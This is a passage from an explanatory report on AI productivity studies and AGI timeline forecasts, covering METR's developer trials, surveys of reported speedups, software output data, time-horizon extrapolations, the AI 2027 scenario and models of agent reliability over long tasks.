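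The last of the five is the developers' optimism. They didn't have to use AI, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Perhaps some did notice but kept using it because the work was easier. One said that using AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. But a preference for easier work can't explain why the developers believed they had been faster with AI.

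With only 16 developers, the evidence for any single explanation is weak. For example, the only developer known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work faster with AI, which suggested that the others just needed practice. Then a second developer, who had been slower with AI, reported having already had over 100 hours. Together, the two showed no speedup.

Users can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one, in which programmers using GitHub Copilot finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster than programmers without it. The Copilot users estimated their gain at only about 35%. Because people misjudge AI's effect on their speed in both directions, optimism can't fully explain their errors.

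### What the follow-up studies found

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer AI tools, involving ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Over more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include a small slowdown.

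Missing developers and tasks were a more serious problem for the trial than wide intervals. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the study because they might have had to do them without AI. One left out any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

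METR believes that the missing tasks were mostly ones on which AI helps a lot, so the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one. This assumes that developers know where AI helps them. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, but developers don't need very good judgement to notice a difference as large as two hours versus 20.

One way to avoid the problem is to give everyone AI and compare two models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the other group did in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

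The pilot doesn't show how fast people would have been without AI. But Fable 5 would be no better than working alone only if Opus 4.6 had made the task take 80% longer than it would have without AI, a far greater slowdown than in the 2025 trial. The task also suited AI well, because a computer can measure how fast a program runs.

The slowdown finding therefore applies to early 2025 and is not evidence that current AI slows experts down. How much faster AI makes them is still uncertain. The finding that skilled users can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them has not gone out of date in the same way, because a better model makes people faster but doesn't help them know how long they would have taken without it.

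Meanwhile, the speedups people report from AI have grown. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

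METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the trial, or they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI.

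*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found more positive results when studies asked people about their productivity than when they measured it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, found a gap of about 70 percentage points between the largest gains, reported by users and vendors, and the smallest, measured independently. But the studies covered different people and tools, so misjudgement probably explains only part of the gap.

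### Faster work and more valuable work

The respondents' answers about speed and value could both be right, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code changes. At first each document or change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer still divides the day equally:

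| | Documents | Code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 4 |
| With AI | 4 | 8 |

The engineer could now do the old day's work in six hours instead of eight, which is 33% faster. The new day's work would once have taken 12 hours, so by that measure the engineer is 50% faster. The gain in value depends on how useful the extra code is. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises 41%, from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.7.

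The gap grows quickly as AI improves. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the same calculations give 67% for the old tasks, 200% for the new ones and 124% for value. People who compare today's work with how long it would have taken by hand get the 200% figure, the largest of the three.

The extra work may be worth very little. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy, such as building an interactive chart that nobody really needed. An engineer who finishes one in ten minutes instead of two days has saved almost two days on that task, but wouldn't have done it without AI.

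METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the AI-assisted tasks that seven of its technical staff did in January 2026 would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By that estimate, AI made each of them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. METR thinks the true productivity gains were much lower, partly because staff used AI mainly where they expected it to help. In a sample of eight code changes by one person, about half of the estimated time was for work that the person wouldn't have done without AI.

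### From more code to more products

Employers can count what their programmers produce instead of asking them how much they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year, measured in pull requests, or proposed code changes. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

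AI accounted for only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the goal.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring. But developers usually reverse a change only when something has clearly gone wrong, so the reversal rate would not reflect code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

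The gain was about 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. That fits METR's first trial, in which AI did poorly on large, old projects. A programmer who works only on new software may therefore be right about how much AI helps their own work and still overestimate how much it helps others.

People can also underestimate AI when they first use it. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, but it had roughly doubled after nine months. The models improved during those months, so practice can't account for all of the increase. Still, someone who gave up on AI after a week would have seen little of its benefit.

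More pull requests don't necessarily lead to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the AI users' output at each stage as a multiple of the matched developers' output. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version ready for people to use.

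| Stage | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but this comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the 180% includes commits by agents that work on their own. Eastwood writes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents can't release software directly. Excluding these agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

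Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do after AI has written the code, such as reviewing it and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for this human work. In a simplified version of their model, with a single step and equal weights,

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

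The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. The programmer's doubled speed is real, but the company gets only about a fifth more software unless the later work speeds up too.

AI could take over more of the later work, as it did with reviewing at He's company, but that may not relieve people much at first. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI reviewers reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code.

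Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, and counting releases doesn't measure how much each one contains, so AI's effect on finished software could be larger than 30%.

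### Productivity claims and AGI dates

People who forecast AGI pay attention to productivity inside AI companies, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring AGI sooner. In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the median respondent said AI had made them four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a gain of that size, if real, would be a reason to expect AGI much sooner.

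Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, made a lower estimate from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors were merging per day, which was eight times as much as in 2021–2024. If coding is half of a researcher's job and AI doesn't help with the other half, a standard economic model gives a total gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5, partly because AI speeds up important code less than routine code. Others at METR disagree with the estimate.

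By October the staff's answers had risen to about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The answers came from informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. After examining the company's research for 11 weeks, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

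The two figures measure different things, since progress depends on computing power as well as on researchers. Kwa cites a rough rule that the speed of progress grows with researchers' productivity to the power of 0.55, if computing power stays on its usual path. By that rule, researchers who were 12 times as productive would make progress 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast, which is above METR's range. Doubling the speed of progress would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. Some of the latest gains may not have reached finished models yet, but the staff's answers still look too high. Even so, making two years' progress in one is an enormous speedup, and anyone who dismissed the staff's reports altogether would have missed it.

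## Extending a trend to general intelligence

The main quantitative argument for AGI arriving soon extrapolates from past progress. Language models have improved steadily with time and with the computing power companies put into them, so a forecaster can extend the trend to human level. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic who lists three measures that have grown exponentially and concludes that "extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines." The best known of the three is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

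### How METR measures the time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The 50% horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

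A model's time horizon does not mean that it can do every task up to that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The growth has been fast. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR originally put the doubling time at about seven months. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

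A separate measure gives nearly the same rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months.

### Working out a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

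months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours, a working day, would take log₂(8 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2.4 doublings, or 9.7 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 16.9 months if it doubles every seven. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 6.8 doublings.

On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. The newest figure comes from a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week (taken here as 40 hours) and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

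| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours (April 2026) | 8 hours | 2.4 | February 2027 | September 2027 |
| 1.5 hours (April 2026) | 167 hours | 6.8 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 3.1 hours (May 2026) | 8 hours | 1.4 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| 3.1 hours (May 2026) | 167 hours | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
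| 40 hours (November 2026) | 167 hours | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |

The bottom row isn't comparable with the others. Faisal doesn't give a success rate for the 40 hours, but it is probably 50%, the rate METR usually quotes. An 80% horizon is much shorter. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

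If Astra's 80% horizon is also about a tenth of its 50% horizon, it is four hours. Naam's estimates, derived from the Epoch index, are higher, at six to nine hours. If the 80% horizon was four to nine hours in November and doubles every four months, it would reach a working month between April and September 2028, close to the dates calculated from the spring measurements.

For a distant target, the doubling time matters far more than the latest measurement. A doubling time of seven months instead of four makes every wait 75% longer, which moves the date for tasks that take a working month from July 2028 to April 2030. Doubling the starting horizon brings a date forward by only one doubling time. For the eight-hour target, the doubling time and the latest measurement matter about equally. The choice between 50% and 80% success also matters, since a tenfold difference in horizon is 3.3 doublings,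 or 13 months at the faster rate, so two people can honestly get dates a year apart from the same graph.

### How well the line has predicted

Simple extrapolation has a good record here, as it did in the 2022 forecasting tournament. When its forecasts have been wrong recently, progress has mostly been faster than predicted.

The LEAP experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which matched the old, slow trend. Doubling every seven months from April's 1.5 hours gives 3.4 hours, while doubling every four months gives 6.4. Mythos nearly reached 3.4 hours in May.

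The experts' forecast of eight hours by 2030 fell well below the trend. It implies that the horizon, after reaching 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, will double only about once every two and a half to three years, which is slower than METR has ever measured. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, or they may have answered each question separately, as AI researchers seem to have done in the older surveys.

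People who followed the trend closely also underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress looked faster. By early March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software felt "much too conservative".

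Predictions of a sudden departure from the trend have been less accurate, at least in 2025. Greenblatt had found reasonably compelling arguments that companies would scale up reinforcement learning (training by reward) enough for the 50% horizon to reach eight hours by about August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. In 2026 he made the opposite mistake, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, while METR later estimated a factor of about two for Anthropic.

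The measurements are rough. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about five to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and too few harder tasks remained to pin down its upper limit. Even the enlarged set of January 2026 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). In a March note, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves could double a recent model's 80% horizon. The November set has longer tasks, but METR mostly estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it.

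Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't add the same amount of difficulty each time, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, yet the time horizon has grown faster since. If that faster growth is real and not noise, it is more impressive than it looks on the graph.

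### Whether the inputs can keep growing

A trend in ability depends on trends in computing power, data, electricity and money, and some of these clearly can't continue for long. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI agents cost about $1,500 a day in September 2026 and $2,400 in October, at the prices customers pay. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would bring the cost to around $700,000 a day.

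Reinforcement learning may have temporarily sped up the growth of models' time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 data, calculates that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the difference to companies using a rising share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. A share that rises from 1% to 50% can't rise fiftyfold again, so the post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Growing tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so if Faisal's figure of 3.6 months is right, growth had not slowed by November.

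The philosopher Toby Ord makes a stronger argument, about computing. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every fragment, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of fragments before it gets any feedback on its answer, so each further improvement takes an enormous amount of computing. Ord calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning by the same factor again would take five times the world's annual electricity generation and a million new data centres, for a modest gain.

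This is a serious objection to reaching AGI by scaling up current methods. It is a weaker objection to the trend itself, because companies can also find training methods that need less computing power. METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and, Infobae reports, saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind about possible limits several times during the assessment and said it was not confident in that conclusion. Anthropic also removed the analysis of these limits from the published version.

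### AI 2027 and its critics

The best-known forecast from such trends is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. As *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. They pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. People took the scenario seriously partly because a similar forecast that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, had turned out largely right. However, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he had forecast, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear.

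The model behind the scenario included a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. This assumption is very powerful. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. The total time for all future doublings is then

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

so the horizon would become infinite in 40 months, whether it started at one minute or one day. There is a reason to expect some acceleration, since better AI can help to build the next AI. But the forecast then depends mainly on that 10%, which is very hard to estimate from a few years of noisy data.

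Critics soon noticed that progress was behind the curve. In a discussion in *tdko's Shortform* that began with a post by tdo (2025), one commenter pointed out that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes in August. Another noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified that month, when the best was about 75%. They were right about 2025. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, and the best SWE-bench score was below 81% at the end of the year. But Mythos reached 3.1 hours about four months into 2026, so the curve was too early by months rather than years.

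In January 2026 the AI Futures Project reviewed its staff's forecasts in AI Digest's survey about 2025. Jonas Vollmer finished 10th, ahead of Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo. Vollmer expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo expected too much on RE-Bench. The staff did particularly well on cybersecurity and on how little the public would worry about AI. The review graded individual forecasts, not AI 2027. Kokotajlo said of the latter, "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario."

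A few weeks earlier, the project had published a new model that, according to 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, took more account of shortages of electricity, chips and data centres. Its central dates were May 2031 for AI that can program almost entirely by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo's own forecast for AGI as "around 2030", though some news reports presented 2034 as his new date.

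In November 2026 the project returned its forecast to 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" (AI that can take over all of AI research) in 2027, where he had expected it in about 2030. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had thought such fast acceleration only about 4% likely. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

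It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but the evidence here relies heavily on one company's internal data. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmark index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that higher spending explains much of the acceleration, while METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't. OpenAI's progress looks far steadier. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models gained 16.4 points a year on the company's own version of the Epoch index after August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's longer-run estimate of 14.

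### The case that language models won't become AGI

Some sceptics accept that the trend lines are rising but deny that they lead to AGI. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%. Bouchard requires an AGI to learn from as few examples as a person does and to match people in reliability, originality and adapting to new situations. Bouchard argues that language models mostly memorise huge numbers of examples and extend them slightly to similar cases. On this view, more training adds skills but not the ability to learn quickly, and benchmarks can't show the difference because their builders choose tasks that models can attempt and computers can grade.

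AI systems can need far more practice than people to master a skill. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar became one of the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II by imitating human games and then practising for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have practised for only about 23 years. For most skills, such as psychotherapy or private negotiation, nobody has recorded enough examples to make up for such slow learning.

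Bouchard also argued that scaling was reaching its limits. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had said that the gains from training on more text had levelled off, and Epoch AI's median estimate was that developers would run out of text in 2028. Most researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that scaling current methods would be enough to produce AGI.

Some of this now looks wrong. Bouchard wrote that models had not produced any new scientific discovery or theoretical insight, and did not expect agents to improve quickly. Within about a year, AI had solved famous problems in mathematics and become far better at freelance projects. A system that only memorised and slightly adapted its examples should not have been able to do this. The argument that models learn slowly holds up better, since companies still train them on far more text than any person could read.

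But slow learning may not matter for every definition of AGI. LEAP's definition only requires a system to do the work well at a reasonable price. A company could train a model once, at enormous expense, and spread that expense over millions of copies, so the model could meet LEAP's definition without meeting Bouchard's.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that even if language models don't lead to AGI, something else might do so quickly. In 2018, language models were little more than a research paper or two, and the best AI could not pass a science test for 13-year-olds. Seven years later, language models passed doctoral exams. This would have sounded absurd in 2018, and a new method could likewise go from obscurity to AGI within seven years.

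Bouchard answered that those seven years had produced a lot of progress but not AGI, and that even people with short timelines expected to need at least two more years. The blogger titotal added that today's software and hardware suit today's methods and might help a new method less than Byrnes assumed. Byrnes agreed that only some of the software and hardware would carry over.

Byrnes's example shows that Bouchard's upper limit of 0.1% for AGI by 2032 is too confident, though it can't show that a new method will arrive soon. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Bouchard's argument is wrong, and a 10% chance of AGI by 2032 if it is. That alone gives a 0.2% chance, twice the limit.

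### From long tasks to general intelligence

METR's line can be extended to predict when models will complete longer software tasks, but it provides no evidence that a model able to do them would be AGI. The AI Futures Project wrote that the accuracy of AI Digest's forecasters on benchmarks would "naively" suggest that they were also right to expect HLMI by 2030. But forecasters who expected it later had been about as accurate, so accuracy on benchmarks gave no reason to prefer either date.

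METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks are tidier than real work, and its human completion times are for people new to a project, such as freelancers, who need longer than the usual staff. METR has found that horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but differ greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

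This matters because AGI has to be good at nearly everything, so its arrival date depends on the last fields to get there. If the horizon in some office job is a thousandth of the one in software and doubles equally fast, it is ten doublings behind. Ten doublings take more than three years if each takes four months, and almost six years if each takes seven months.

New data from the AI companies suggest that the gap is large even within computing. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 46% of tasks of that length for OpenAI's researchers in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. From data like these, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on real work at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The estimates derived from the Epoch index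 are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and Naam estimates that the original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too high.

A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam acknowledges this and puts more weight on growth, arguing that OpenAI's horizon for real work grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. If so, the gap will widen beyond 20 months. The finding is important but rests on a few months of data. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If researchers hand over harder work each month, the success rate will understate the progress.

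METR's November update also tested work that a computer can't grade. METR asked models to design new AI tests for its own researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. On test design, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are still too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend.

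### Two readings of the same evidence

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, 2026, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

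Two weeks later the researcher Ege Erdil gave a much later forecast in a debate that Patel published, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. His median date for full automation is 2040. He sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Part of the ten-year difference comes from the forecasts' different targets, because AI could match the best experts in every field years before it does all of the work. Erdil's 20% is also a substantial probability. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree widely about timelines, even when they agree on definitions.

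Patel's forecast depends on AI research being like mathematics. Parts of it are, because a computer can measure whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write software for running finished models, even though a computer can test that software too. OpenAI's researchers said people had supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but one who works on the first stage of training said an agent had suggested important ones. Another believed he was still better than the models at judging which ideas were worth trying, but was not at all sure this would last.

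## Why dependable performance arrives later than demonstrations

METR's most quoted time horizons give the length of task that a model completes half the time. Few employers would keep an accountant who failed that often. Models usually reach 50% success on tasks of a given length long before they reach 99%, so people who judge a system by its successes tend to expect it in daily use too early.

### How small failure rates add up

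Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a failure at any step ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the job is pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that gets 99% of steps right would have to make a hundredth as many errors to complete 99% of 100-step jobs. An engineer who sees how often individual steps succeed may therefore wrongly think that the system is almost finished.

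Demonstrations can hide unreliability because the presenter needs only one success. A system with a 37% chance of finishing a job has a 99% chance of finishing it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.63¹⁰). A company could film the successful attempt without faking anything, and a customer would still see the system fail nearly two times out of three.

### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Its 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom:

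chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

In this model, the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). The table also shows the delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given task length and each of the other horizons reaching it. Ord assumed that horizons double every seven months, and the last column uses the more recent doubling time of about four months.

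| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 66 months | 38 months |

If a model can do week-long tasks half the time, a company that needs 99% success would have to wait about two more years, even at the faster rate.

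METR measured a wider gap than the factor of about three that Ord's model predicts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its original paper on time horizons, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, a factor of about ten.

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from how METR fits its curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the whole curve. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours, which reduced the ratio between them to about four.

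Nobody has properly measured a 99% horizon. METR says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could badly distort the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that nobody knows whether they will grow that fast without data at 95% or 99%.

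### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In the half-life model, any mistake ends the attempt, but a worker can often notice and correct one. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step corrected nine-tenths of its mistakes, its effective rate would rise to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%.

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He had been persuaded by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

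chance of success = exp(−(task length ÷ λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the scale and k describes how the risk changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if k is 1, as in the half-life model, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

A lower k improves an agent's chances on very long tasks but worsens them on short ones. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while a k of 0.6 gives 37 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it can give a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's does. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

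A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same falling risk even if agents never recovered from their mistakes. Suppose half of the tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 60%. In the first hour, 35% of all attempts fail. In the second hour, only about 25% of the remaining attempts fail, because most attempts at the hard tasks have already ended.

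*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve can't distinguish between these explanations, so it uses repeated attempts at the same tasks. If an agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others of the same length, the tasks differ a lot in difficulty. After accounting for these differences, Zhao found no clear sign that the risk of failure falls during a task for any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the risk seemed to rise. This result depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, and in METR's newer data it changes with how METR obtained the human completion times.

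Studies also disagree about how well agents recover from mistakes. METR's original paper found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an early GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions. But *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents rarely notice their first mistake and seldom recover from it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest model only 16.7%. The strongest model made errors on just 6% of problems, compared with 34% for GPT-3.5, so its errors were probably harder to fix.

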